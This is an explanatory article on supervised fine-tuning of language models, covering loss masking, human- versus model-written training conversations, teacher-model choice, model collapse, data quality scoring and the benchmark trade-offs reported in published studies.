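# Fine-Tuning Language Models on Human-Written and Model-Generated Conversations: Quality Weighting, Targeted Corrections and Benchmark Regressions

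## How a model is trained on example conversations

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a pretrained language model on example conversations, teaching it to predict the assistant's words. This turns a model that continues any text into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and stops when it has finished. By 2026, other language models usually write most of the example replies, and people write the rest. Developers mostly work on finding examples, deciding how much each should count, and checking whether training on them has damaged any of the model's earlier abilities.

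### From predicting text to predicting replies

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence, it computes a probability for each token that might come next. During pretraining, developers feed it a large body of text and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Google's *LaMDA* (2022), a report on an early dialogue model, describes pretraining on 2.81 trillion tokens of web pages and public dialogue. The company Reflection used 23.8 trillion tokens for the model in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

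This stage produces a base model, which has a great deal of knowledge but no particular role. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, because web pages do both. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) attribute this to the training objective, since predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

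SFT keeps the prediction task and changes the text. Software joins each conversation into one long sequence and inserts role markers, special tokens that show whose turn is beginning. A conversation in which a user asks for the capital of Australia and gets a one-word answer becomes this:

| Stretch of the sequence | Mask |
|---|---|
| Marker that opens the user's turn | 0 |
| The question about Australia's capital | 0 |
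| Marker that opens the assistant's turn | 0 |
| The word "Canberra" and a full stop | 1 |
| Marker that ends the reply | 1 |

Only tokens with a mask value of 1 count toward the loss, the number that training is meant to lower. The model still reads the tokens with a value of 0, so the question affects every prediction in the reply. The end marker has a value of 1 because the model has to learn when to stop.

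With the mask written as $m$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\frac{\sum_i \sum_t m_{i,t}\,\log p_\theta(x_{i,t} \mid x_{i,<t})}{\sum_i \sum_t m_{i,t}}$$

Here $i$ runs over the conversations and $t$ over the positions in each one, $x_{i,t}$ is the token at a position, $x_{i,<t}$ is everything before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to that token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each assistant token in the examples, averaged over all those tokens. Suppose "Canberra" is a single token and the model gives it a probability of 0.25, then gives the full stop 0.8 and the end marker 0.9. The three terms are 1.39, 0.22 and 0.11, and the loss is 0.57. Training adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with the next batch of conversations.

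If every $m$ is 1, the formula becomes the pretraining loss. *Pearl-Chat* (2026) describes a small model for the Luganda language that was trained for 3,000 steps with every token counted, then for 1,000 with only the assistant's tokens counted. Some authors, such as Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *SFTMix*, leave out the division and define the standard loss as a sum over the reply tokens. This changes the size of the loss but not the relative weight of the tokens in a batch.

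In an unweighted loss, every counted token has the same weight, so conversations with longer replies count for more. A reply of a thousand tokens adds a hundred times as many terms to the loss as a reply of ten. A collection balanced by number of conversations can therefore be unbalanced by number of tokens.

The usual argument for masking the user's words, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is that loss on the prompt directs training signal to the wrong task and can lead the model to memorise prompts. Commercial developers also mask prompts. *Command A* (2025), on Cohere's model for business use, describes a cross-entropy loss (the formula above) with the prompt tokens masked out. Masking is still a convention, and Xiao and colleagues list training on the instructions as well among the suggested improvements to SFT.

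When a conversation has several assistant turns, developers can compute the loss on all of them or only some. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), an early comparison of open training sets, computes it on every assistant turn and masks every user turn. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) computes it only on the final reply of its multi-turn chat examples. NVIDIA left some mediocre replies in the earlier turns so that the model would learn to recover from a poor start, and computing the loss on those turns would have taught it to write mediocre replies.

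### Who wrote the prompt and who wrote the reply

The loss is calculated the same way whether a person or a model wrote the conversation. Authorship still matters to developers, because the model learns the knowledge, errors and style of whoever wrote the replies, and the prompts determine which situations it is trained on.

In the oldest arrangement, people write both sides of the conversation. For example, OpenAI's customers typed requests and hired contractors wrote the answers. Data is called human-authored if a person wrote the replies. A developer can also have a model answer prompts from real users. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* begins its chat examples this way, with opening prompts from public collections such as WildChat, a set of logged conversations between people and chatbots. The teacher model, GLM-5, writes several candidate replies to each prompt, and a reward model (a model trained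 on preference judgments to score replies) picks the best.

From the second turn onward, a model also writes the user's messages, following handwritten strategies such as asking for clarification or challenging an assumption. The Allen Institute for AI used language models to write the user's requests, the assistant's messages and the simulated tools' responses in one set of 200,000 tool-use examples for *Olmo 3* (2025), its openly documented family of models. All of this is synthetic data, even when a person wrote the opening prompt.

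Self-generated data is synthetic data in which the replies come from the model under training or an earlier version of it. Reflection made much of Beam's SFT data this way, sampling from an older checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and keeping the samples that passed filters for correctness and quality. The reason for using a model's own replies is clearest when the training is about the model itself. To teach Beam to decline questions it could not answer, Reflection needed examples that matched what Beam knew, and another model would have declined the wrong questions.

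Some data fits none of these boxes neatly. When a person corrects a model's draft, both have written the reply.

### How mixing became normal

Much of the early dialogue data was written partly by people and partly by models. For *LaMDA* (2022), crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with the model, and other workers rated whether its replies were sensible, specific or interesting. In separate sessions, workers looked up the model's factual claims and rewrote its statements to agree with what they found. Google used the ratings to train the model to judge replies, then used its judgments to select 800,000 good turns from 2.5 million in the pretraining dialogues.

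OpenAI's InstructGPT, from the same year, follows the classic approach more closely. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and built an SFT set of about 13,000 prompts, some from users and some from the contractors, with replies written by hand. After SFT and further training on human rankings, people preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The demonstrations were only part of the training, but the result was strong evidence that a modest amount of human effort could change a model's behaviour more than a hundredfold increase in size.

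In 2023 developers tried several ways of getting such data more cheaply. LIMA used 1,000 carefully curated examples. Stanford trained Alpaca on 52,000 instructions and replies generated by an OpenAI model, and Vicuna was trained on conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share. OpenAssistant recruited volunteers to write both sides of its conversations. Some of the cheaper data was poor. When Xiao and colleagues examined the 50 Alpaca examples that a Llama model predicted least confidently, they found that 44% were noisy or unanswered instructions.

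By 2024 the mixture, the full set of training conversations with a share for each source, had grown to around a million examples, most of them written by models. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing It in Post*, analyzed two widely used mixtures. Tulu 3, with 0.94 million examples, combines requests from real users and existing collections with prompts that GPT-4o generated to fill gaps in mathematics, coding, safety and instruction following. SmolTalk, with 1.04 million, relies heavily on model-written dialogue and rewriting tasks. About 95% of Tulu 3 is single-turn, meaning one user message and one reply, while 70% of SmolTalk is multi-turn. Mathematics makes up 36% of Tulu 3 and 23% of SmolTalk.

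*Olmo 3* shows how this practice had developed by the end of 2025. Its instruction mixture holds 2.15 million prompts. Roughly 15% concern code, 14% come from WildChat, and a third of one percent come from OpenAssistant, a dataset written by volunteers. The developers replaced replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with replies from GPT-4.1, removed the written-out reasoning from examples that had it, filtered the set, and tested candidate additions one category at a time against a base mix of 100,000 examples. They started training from a checkpoint that had already been through SFT on long reasoning examples, rather than from a base model, and this raised the average over ten benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8.

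### What follows SFT, and what it can cost

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. HumanEval, for example, runs the short programs a model writes against tests, and IFEval checks whether a reply follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit. A score is meaningful mainly in comparison with that of a baseline checkpoint, the saved model chosen for comparison, and the choice of baseline can determine whether a result counts as a gain or a regression. Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B, separately on the SmolTalk and Tulu mixtures. The base model solved 34.8% of HumanEval, the SmolTalk version 54.5% and the Tulu version 58.5%. The SmolTalk version is therefore a large improvement in coding over the base model, but a regression of four points if the baseline is a Tulu-trained model already in use.

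SFT is also seldom the last stage of training, so later stages can change a score measured right after it. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own replies, a reward model or an automatic check grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Olmo 3* adds a step between SFT and RL, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of a better and a worse reply. The stages contribute unevenly to the scores of its 32-billion-parameter instruction model.

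| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, graded by a model) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |

Instruction following was almost at its final level after SFT, while much of the improvement in mathematics came later. The chat score rose during DPO and then fell ten points during RL, so a later stage can undo earlier gains as well as repair earlier losses.

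*Nemotron 3 Ultra* and Beam both finish with on-policy distillation, in which the model writes a reply and specialised teacher models supply their own probability for each token in it. This gives the model practice at continuing from its own mistakes. It gets no such practice in SFT, where it always predicts the next token after a beginning that someone else wrote (teacher forcing).

Developers disagree about how much SFT to do when such stages follow. Reflection kept it short, using it to teach the reply format, tool-calling syntax and behaviours that RL could then strengthen, because RL cannot reinforce a behaviour that never appears. NVIDIA used far more, including 3.7 million mathematics examples for *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, but later warned in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) that very long SFT can reduce how much a model gains from RL.

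SFT can improve a model's conversational ability while making it worse at solving problems. OpenAI saw benchmark losses with InstructGPT during the RL stage, and the category tests for *Olmo 3*, which its developers ran on the older OLMo 2, show the same kind of trade-off within SFT. Adding instruction-following examples to the base mix raised IFEval from 61.7 to 74.1, but the code score fell from 23.2 to 14.6 and the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 29.5 to 24.7. The average over all the benchmarks still rose from 29.0 to 30.7, so these losses would not be visible from the average alone.

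HumanEval has 164 problems, and those code scores correspond to 38 solved before and 24 after. A drop of 14 problems in a single comparison is more a warning than a precise measurement. Adding conversations doesn't always lower the code score. In the same series of tests, WildChat examples raised the chat score from 5.8 to 19.2 without changing the code score.

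## Choosing who writes the conversations

A developer assembling an SFT set chooses who writes the prompts, who writes the replies and, if a model writes them, which model. Many comparisons of "human" and "synthetic" data change several of these choices at once, so their results look more contradictory than they are.

### Who writes the prompts

The cheapest human prompts are those people have already typed into chatbots, but developers have to clean public logs such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M before using them. In *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) started with the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, dropped the toxic ones, kept only the opening message of each and removed duplicates, which left 453,889 prompts.

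Ma and colleagues then compared human-written prompts with prompts from Magpie, a family of datasets made by giving an instruction-tuned model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, so that the model writes the message itself. Llama-3.1-405B wrote the replies to both sets of prompts, and the team trained Llama-3.1-8B on 49,052 examples of each. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn tasks on which GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, the model trained on human prompts scored 6.20 and the one trained on Magpie prompts scored 5.61. With replies from Gemma-2-27B and 200,000 examples, the scores were 6.50 and 5.82.

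GPT-4's preferences probably matter little here, because both student models were trained on responses from the same teacher. Selection is a bigger concern. Ma and colleagues kept only the 49,052 best-scored of some 453,000 examples with human prompts but used the whole Magpie set, which may explain part of the gap. In the Gemma comparison, the model trained on human prompts still scored 6.40 without any selection, though its training set was then more than twice as large as the other one.

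Keeping only opening messages can also weaken a model's later replies. OLMo-2-13B scored 7.50 on first turns and 5.39 on second turns after training on these single-turn examples, compared with 7.16 and 6.50 after training on a multi-turn Magpie set. Translation can make human prompts usable in another language, but it doesn't add local knowledge. The models that Ma and colleagues trained on Japanese translations remained weak on questions about Japanese culture.

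Model-written prompts tend to be narrow unless something forces variety. In *INSTRUCT-SKILLMIX*, Kaur, Park and colleagues (2024) force it through random selection. They ask GPT-4-Turbo to list topics, then the skills each topic requires and the types of request it attracts. Software picks two skills and a request type at random, and GPT-4-Turbo writes a prompt that needs both skills, along with a reply. Five hundred skills give about 125,000 pairs. One pair, critical thinking and literature, produced a prompt in which a high-school English teacher planning a unit on American novels asks for activities with expected outcomes. Making 4,000 examples cost less than $600.

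Kaur and colleagues also had GPT-4-Turbo answer prompts from older collections, and trained Mistral-7B on 1,000 examples from each.

| Source of the 1,000 prompts | Who wrote them | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct-SkillMix | GPT-4-Turbo, steered | 38.3 | 7.33 |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT users | 26.0 | 7.19 |
| UltraChat | GPT-3.5 | 25.6 | 7.39 |
| Alpaca, random | GPT-3.5 | 23.5 | 6.93 |
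| Alpaca, longest replies | GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 6.99 |

In AlpacaEval 2, a GPT-4 judge compares the model's replies to 805 prompts with those of a reference model, and the score is a win rate corrected for length. Here model-written prompts beat real users' prompts by 12 points, the reverse of what Ma and colleagues found. The most likely explanation is that Magpie uses whatever prompts the model generates, while Instruct-SkillMix asks for detailed requests, which get fuller replies from the teacher. The advantage also depends on the test, as the top three sets score almost the same on MT-Bench. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the replies, Instruct-SkillMix led ShareGPT on AlpacaEval (25.5% to 19.8%) but trailed it on MT-Bench (6.88 to 7.06).

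In Instruct-SkillMix's headline result, Llama-3-8B trained on 4,000 examples scored 42.8% on AlpacaEval 2, ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 40.5%. Two older 13-billion-parameter models scored far lower. Vicuna, trained on shared ChatGPT logs, reached 11.7%, and UltraLM, trained on 1.5 million synthetic examples, reached 9.9%. But those models had weaker bases and weaker teachers. Changing only the teacher, from the original GPT-4 to GPT-4-Turbo, on the same 1,000 Alpaca prompts raised Mistral-7B from 10.1% to 19.6%. On WildBench, which has harder requests and penalizes bad answers, the Llama model scored −36.9, behind Claude 3 Opus at −21.2. Kaur and colleagues themselves warn that the results look stronger than they are. The gains also stopped at around 4,000 examples.

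The judge is also a problem, because GPT-4 models both wrote the training replies and graded the test. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measures how much a judge favours students trained on its own output. The average score was 23.6% when one model was both teacher and judge, 8.9% for two models from the same series, and 2.8% for different series in one family. To check for this bias, Kaur and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus to regrade some students trained on an earlier version of their data. The win rate of the student with 4,000 examples rose from 29.8% to 44.2%, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which they had not trained, rose from 34.4% to 42.3%. GPT-4's preference for its own prose therefore can't be the main cause of the students' win rates. Both judges may still favour long, well-organised model prose, and swapping one for the other would not reveal a bias they share.

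Whether to write new prompts depends on how many times the developer can query the teacher model for each existing prompt. Scale AI's *Balancing Cost and Effectiveness of Synthetic Data Generation Strategies for Fine-Tuning LLMs* compares new answers to existing prompts, rephrased prompts and entirely new prompts. New answers worked best with only a few queries per existing prompt, and new prompts worked best with many.

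### Who writes the replies

Human-written replies are expensive. Kaur and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that InstructGPT took 20,000 hours of human work. The quality of the replies also varies, because some writers take care and others do the minimum. To imitate this, Kaur and colleagues had a model write bad replies for a fifth of a set of 2,000. Mistral-7B's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 36.2% to 31.6% when the bad replies were only a paragraph long, and to 24.6% when they were long but sloppy and unhelpful.

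With the earlier version of the data, sloppy replies lowered the AlpacaEval win rate from 31.6% to 0.8% but the WildBench score only from −43.5 to −47.5, so the AlpacaEval result needs checking before anyone relies on it. No person wrote any of these replies, so the results don't show how often real contractors write sloppy ones.

Mathematics allows a cleaner comparison, because a program can check the final answer without a judge. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) kept the human-written problems of the MATH dataset and changed only who wrote the solutions. After training on the human solutions, Gemma-2-2B solved 17% of 500 test problems and Llama-3.1-8B solved 19%, no better than the base models did with four worked examples in the prompt. After training on solutions by Gemma-2-27B, both solved 23%. Training on model-written programs also gave better results than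 training on human-written ones on a set of short Python problems.

Gemma-2-2B also learned more from model solutions that ended in a wrong answer than from correct human ones. Chandra and colleagues attribute this to familiarity. The student's loss on model-written solutions is lower from the start, which means they are closer to what it would write itself, and many of the failed solutions contain sound steps. Human solutions also worked better after a model paraphrased them. Correctness still matters a lot. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target, students trained on correct solutions solved 34% to 38% of the test, compared with 16% to 21% for students trained on wrong ones. The students were small, from 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and the figures are the best test accuracy reached at any point in training, which somewhat overstates the performance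 of every method.

There is less evidence for open-ended chat. Kaur and colleagues conclude that synthetic data can be more effective than human data, but their main comparisons don't include a set of human-written replies. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes two versions of an open multilingual model. The version tuned only on human-produced data did worse on certain benchmarks than the one tuned on ChatGPT's output and templated examples, but the prompts also differed. Its developers released the human-data version to show that one can tune a model without depending on another company's model, which is a legitimate reason to accept a lower score.

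A small share of human-written data can still be worth buying. Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, trained Llama-3-8B to check claims against a text and answer questions about a text. They gradually replaced human examples with examples from GPT-3.5-Turbo, keeping the total fixed. On almost all of eight datasets, performance fell only slightly as the synthetic share rose to 90%, then sharply as it rose to 100%. Replacing 125 examples in fully synthetic sets of 5,000 with human ones reliably improved performance. The pattern held when GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the examples.

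Ashok and May fitted a curve in which performance rises with the logarithm of the number of synthetic examples, and used it to estimate how many more synthetic examples would match the gain from 200 human ones. On WANLI, a dataset of statements and whether they follow from a text, it took about 17,700 on average, or nearly 90 synthetic examples for each human one. At that rate, a human example is the better buy if it costs less than 90 synthetic ones. But the estimates vary enormously, with a median of 237 on one dataset and about 37,000 on another, because a logarithmic curve turns small differences in accuracy into huge differences in the number of examples.

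This study used no LLM judge, but its tests may instead favour human training data, because people wrote the test examples and the question-answering score counts words shared with a human answer. Human data did keep its advantage when Ashok and May tested claim checking on a dataset that was not used in training. In the generated data, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the questions and claims as well as the answers, so the 125 human examples may have helped mainly through their questions. That would fit Ma and colleagues' findings about prompts, and it is a reason to spend a small human budget on realistic requests before polished replies.

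### Which model to use as teacher

The strongest model available is often the wrong choice of teacher. For *WILDCHAT-50M*, Feuer and Hegde (2025) used about 10,000 GPU-hours to have more than 50 open models answer the same WildChat prompts. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 250,000 conversations from each of six teachers. All scores are percentages.

| Teacher | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | MATH |
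|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 41.0 | 37 | 30 | 6 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini (52B) | 25.1 | 26 | 29 | 4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.9 | 34 | 31 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.1 | 38 | 33 | 4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 17.3 | 29 | 30 | 3 |
| Command R+ (104B) | 13.4 | 28 | 32 | 4 |

The chat score varies threefold depending on the teacher, while the knowledge and mathematics scores hardly change. The largest teacher produced the worst chat score, and one of the smallest produced the best score for following instructions. The judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and none of the teachers came from OpenAI, so bias towards its own model family can't explain the spread in chat scores, although bias towards a certain style could. IFEval scores, which don't depend on a judge, range from 26 to 38, a wider spread than the margin of error of about 4 points.

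A teacher's own scores are also a poor guide to how well its student will score. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B are practically tied on AlpacaEval, yet their students scored 41.0% and 24.9%. The higher-scoring teacher produced the higher-scoring student on only half of six benchmarks, no better than chance. Students did pick up their teacher's formatting and tone. A student trained on a mix of both teachers' replies scored between the other two.

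*Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (Xu, Jiang et al., 2024) tested 20 teachers on five small base models and found a similar result. Gemma-2-9B was a better teacher than Gemma-2-27B for almost every student, and Llama-3.1-70B was better than Llama-3.1-405B. In one comparison of seven teachers, GPT-4 came last. Training on its replies gave an average of 5.7% on two chat benchmarks, against 16.2% for Qwen2.5-72B. GPT models were the judges, so self-preference should have helped GPT-4. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 scored poorly because its replies were shorter than the judges prefer. If so, the ranking partly reflects how the benchmarks were graded.

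They have another explanation for the poor results of large teachers within a family, which is compatibility. A large model's replies may be too unlike a small model's own text for the small model to learn from them easily. They measure compatibility by the base model's average loss on a teacher's replies before any training. The replies' reward-model score, lowered according to that loss, was a better predictor of which teachers would work than almost any other measure they tried. The compatibility explanation also fits Chandra and colleagues' result with mathematical solutions. A developer can use the loss to shortlist teachers, then do a small training run for each one on identical prompts and compare the students on at least one test that needs no LLM judge.

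Feuer and Hegde used their best chat teacher, Qwen2.5-72B, to answer 246,750 WildChat conversations, and combined these with 99,800 multiple-choice exam items and 20,000 algebra problems in a mixture called Re-Wild. Llama-3.1-8B trained on Re-Wild beat the same model trained on the Tulu 3 mixture on average across nine benchmarks, with about 40% as many examples. The gains were largest in chat and instruction following, and appeared both with and without an LLM judge. The comparison doesn't isolate the teacher's effect, because more than a quarter of Re-Wild consists of exam items, which may help on the knowledge tests. None of the nine benchmarks measures programming, one of the skills that Tulu 3 was built to teach.

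Doubts about copying a teacher go back to *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande and colleagues, 2023). Kaur and colleagues summarise its argument: a model's basic abilities come from pretraining, and even a million SFT examples will not fill most of the gaps pretraining leaves. This still holds up well for general chat data. Training on the 4,000 Instruct-SkillMix examples lifted Llama-3-8B past Claude 3 Opus on AlpacaEval, but raised its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, only from 50.0% to 51.1%. Meta's own instruction-tuned version scores 76.1%.

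Later distillation (training on a stronger model's output) got different results by giving the student worked reasoning on problems with checkable answers. By 2025 developers were using it to build reasoning models, and Chandra and colleagues cite two projects, LIMO and s1, in which about 1,000 well-chosen examples were enough to pass on long step-by-step reasoning. In their own Countdown experiments, the students' scores rose from near zero to more than a third, which is hard to explain as a change of style. These results are consistent with Feuer and Hegde's conclusion that skills such as mathematics pass to the student only when someone has curated the data for that purpose.

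Reasoning makes the choice of teacher harder, because commercial providers usually hide it. *TraceForge* (2026) works around this by training a Qwen model on 10,000 conversations from the Qwen family to reconstruct the reasoning from a question and its answer. The trained model can then supply reasoning for another teacher's answers. An LLM judge gave genuine reasoning an average probability of 0.66 of being genuine, compared with 0.54 for reconstructed reasoning, although reasoning that looks genuine can still be wrong. Even when a teacher's reasoning is available, training another reasoning model on it can make that model worse, according to *Weasel* (2026), which studies agents that operate websites. *Weasel* instead keeps the expert's actions and has the student write its own reasoning for them. Self-generated text can also limit forgetting.

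### Model collapse

Heavy use of model output raises concern about model collapse, the loss of quality that builds up when models train repeatedly on text from earlier models. *ForTIFAI* (2025) attributes it to generated text over-representing likely outputs, which would happen even if the model were a perfect copy of its data. The next model trained on that text increases the skew, and rare cases disappear first. In the late stage described in *Context Collapse* (2026), the output no longer reflects the variety of the original data.

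The outcome depends on what happens to the human data. Suppose each generation replaces it entirely with output from the previous model. For linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, theorists have worked out the test error after $n$ generations:

$$E_n = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n$$

Here $T$ is the number of training examples, $d$ the number of input variables and $\sigma^2$ the amount of noise in the data. With 1,101 examples, 100 variables and a noise of 1, each generation adds 0.1 to the error, which reaches 1.0 after ten generations and keeps growing without limit. If developers instead accumulate data, adding each generation's output to the original human examples, the error stays below a fixed limit. *Position* (2025) calls replacement highly unrealistic, since developers don't delete existing internet data after training a model.

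Theorists disagree about how much protection accumulation gives. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) notes an argument that it only delays collapse, and *Context Collapse* describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt progress. Some of the disagreement comes from using "collapse" for both halted progress and ever-growing error, which is a worse failure. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) takes the middle position that a loop with no human data collapses to a single outcome, while a mixed loop is safe as long as the synthetic share stays under a limit that depends on the task.

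Pretraining experiments have found both harm and benefit from synthetic text. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, pretrained one generation of models on different blends of human and synthetic text. The more synthetic text they used, the worse the models predicted human writing. Average perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from about 21 to 52 on one group of sources. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, had a model rewrite web pages and mixed the results half and half with original pages. Pages rewritten as mathematics problems gave an average benchmark score of 15.3, against 13.8 for the best ordinary web collection, though most of the older rewriting styles they tried did no better than that collection. Rewritten text is still based on a human source, which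 may be why it does less damage. A 27-billion-parameter rewriter did no better than one with 1 billion, which is consistent with the findings on teachers.

These results apply only partly to SFT. Collapse occurs when each generation of a model trains on the previous generation's output, whereas an SFT developer usually collects replies once, from a stronger teacher model. The base model has also already trained on trillions of tokens, and a comparatively small SFT set doesn't replace what it learned from them. Finally, perplexity on human text doesn't measure how useful an assistant is.

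The risk is more direct when a developer repeatedly trains on samples from its own earlier checkpoints. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, ran this loop for five rounds on five models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. In each round the current model wrote new prompts, GPT-5-mini helped to supply verified answers, and the researchers retrained the same starting model on all the data so far, including the original human set. No model collapsed, but with Self-Instruct, a standard method for having a model write its own prompts, all five scored lower than the versions trained on the human data alone. Llama-3-8B, for instance, started at an average of 43.5% on four reasoning benchmarks and reached 44.6% with human data only, but 43.9% with the self-written prompts added. The gaps are small, around a point or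 less, but they are consistent across the models, and most of the grading used exact answer checks.

Average scores also hid that, on GSM8K, Llama-3-8B improved at skills it already had, such as problems about money, but got worse at weak ones such as algebra. Luo and colleagues countered this by using the model's errors to identify the skills it lacked and generating prompts for them. They then kept the prompts on which the model's sampled answers disagreed moderately. This raised Llama-3-8B's score to 45.2%, higher than with human data alone. Without the search for weak skills, the score fell to 43.2%. In a longer run with Llama-3.2-3B, scores were still rising after nine generations, but by less each time.

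## Scoring the quality of a conversation

Any large pool of conversations contains bad examples, whether people or models wrote them, and developers need a way to find them. A quality score is a number that rates how good an example a conversation is. A good example can mean one that is well written or one that is useful for training, and the model may learn more from a clumsy reply than from a correct, well-written one that contains nothing new to it. Scores that take little compute detect defects in the text or measure how difficult it is for the model, while those that take the most estimate how training on the conversation will affect the model.

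### Scoring methods, from cheap to expensive

Filtering by rules takes almost no computation. Software can drop empty replies, broken formatting and exact copies, then look for near-copies by comparing short word sequences. If one conversation has 40 distinct five-word sequences, another has 42 and they share 36, they have 46 distinct sequences between them and their overlap is 36/46, or 0.78. A developer with a limit of 0.7 would keep only one of them. However, rules tend to remove anything unusual. When Djuhera and colleagues tagged the SmolTalk mixture by language, bare sums such as "24 x 17 + 673 - 36.7" were labelled as something other than English, so an English-only rule would have deleted sound arithmetic examples.

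Developers compute difficulty scores by running each conversation through the model they are about to train. The simplest score is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. The answer "Canberra", which had a loss of 0.57 in the earlier example, has a perplexity of 1.8. Developers who select by difficulty keep the conversations with the highest perplexity because they expect a model to learn most from what it can't yet predict. But garbled or wrong replies are also hard to predict, so this method can select them too.

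Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) tries to separate the difficulty of the request from that of the text. It divides the loss on the answer $A$ given the question $Q$ by the loss on the answer alone:

$$\text{IFD} = \frac{s(A \mid Q)}{s(A)}$$

Suppose that without the question the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.001, with the other two tokens unchanged. The loss on the answer alone is then 2.41, and the IFD is 0.57 / 2.41, or 0.24. The question makes the answer much easier to predict, so the example counts as easy, and filtering by IFD would drop it.

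Both kinds of score are sensitive to length. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that IFD picked very brief instructions, averaging 42 tokens, because short texts tend to have very high perplexity. Adding up the loss over a reply instead of averaging it selects simple requests with very long answers.

A reward model gives each reply a number with no fixed scale. Magpie, whose tagging software Djuhera and colleagues used, makes the number easier to interpret by subtracting the reward for a reference model's reply to the same prompt. If the original reply gets 3.1 and the reference reply gets 1.6, the score is +1.5. Reward models often rate long, polished prose more highly, as their human raters did, and their scores also differ by type of task. In Tulu 3, almost all replies to mathematics and coding prompts scored zero or more, while some replies in advice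 and creative writing scored as low as −12, so a single cut-off would mostly remove open-ended conversations.

An LLM judge scores conversations using a rubric, such as a scale from 0 to 5 with a description of each grade. Djuhera and colleagues describe a conversation from SmolTalk or Tulu in which the user asked the assistant to imitate the cartoon character Johnny Bravo but misspelled his name. The judge rated the opening prompt poor but gave the whole conversation a 5 because the assistant played the part consistently. Judges favour polished responses and, as *Preference Leakage* showed, responses from models trained on the judge's own output. Judges also differ in strictness. Qwen2-72B rated far more prompts "excellent" than Llama-3.3-70B did on the same data.

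Some methods make a judge more consistent or cheaper to run. SelectIT has a model rate each example under several wordings of the rubric and lowers the score when the ratings differ. *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) describes DEITA, which uses two ready-made models to score complexity and quality separately, and DS², which corrects a judge's ratings using an estimate of how often the judge confuses one grade with another.

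Human ratings cost more, but a person can look things up. Much of the disagreement between human raters is minor. For example, two raters might give the reply "Canberra" a 5 and a 4 because one of them wanted a full sentence. Hurried raters also reward fluent, confident replies without checking the facts, and this bias is more serious.

The most direct score is a conversation's effect on the trained model. Training once with and once without each of a million conversations is impossible, so developers estimate the effect. LESS compares the direction in which a candidate $x$ would push the model's parameters with the direction in which examples of a target task, $v$, would push them:

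$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_i \eta_i \cos\big(g_i(x),\, g_i(v)\big)$$

Here $g_i$ is the direction at checkpoint $i$ and $\eta_i$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. If the two directions are simplified to (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96, so training on the candidate should help with the target task. The score measures usefulness for the target the developer chose, so it is a poor guide to general quality. Scoring can also require too much computation. Xia and colleagues gave up on a related method, NUGGETS, because it would have needed more than 2,000 hours on 40 data-centre GPUs.

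### How Tulu 3 and SmolTalk scored

*Fixing It in Post* is the most detailed public account of scoring at the scale developers use. Djuhera and colleagues tagged every conversation in both mixtures by task type, prompt quality, difficulty, language and safety, using Llama-3.3-70B as the judge for most tags. Magpie's reward model scored the single-turn replies. Writing a reference version of every exchange in the multi-turn conversations would have taken too many resources, so the judge graded each of these conversations as a whole from 0 to 5. The original software read only the first exchange, so the team changed it to read them all. Fewer than 3% of conversations failed to get usable tags.

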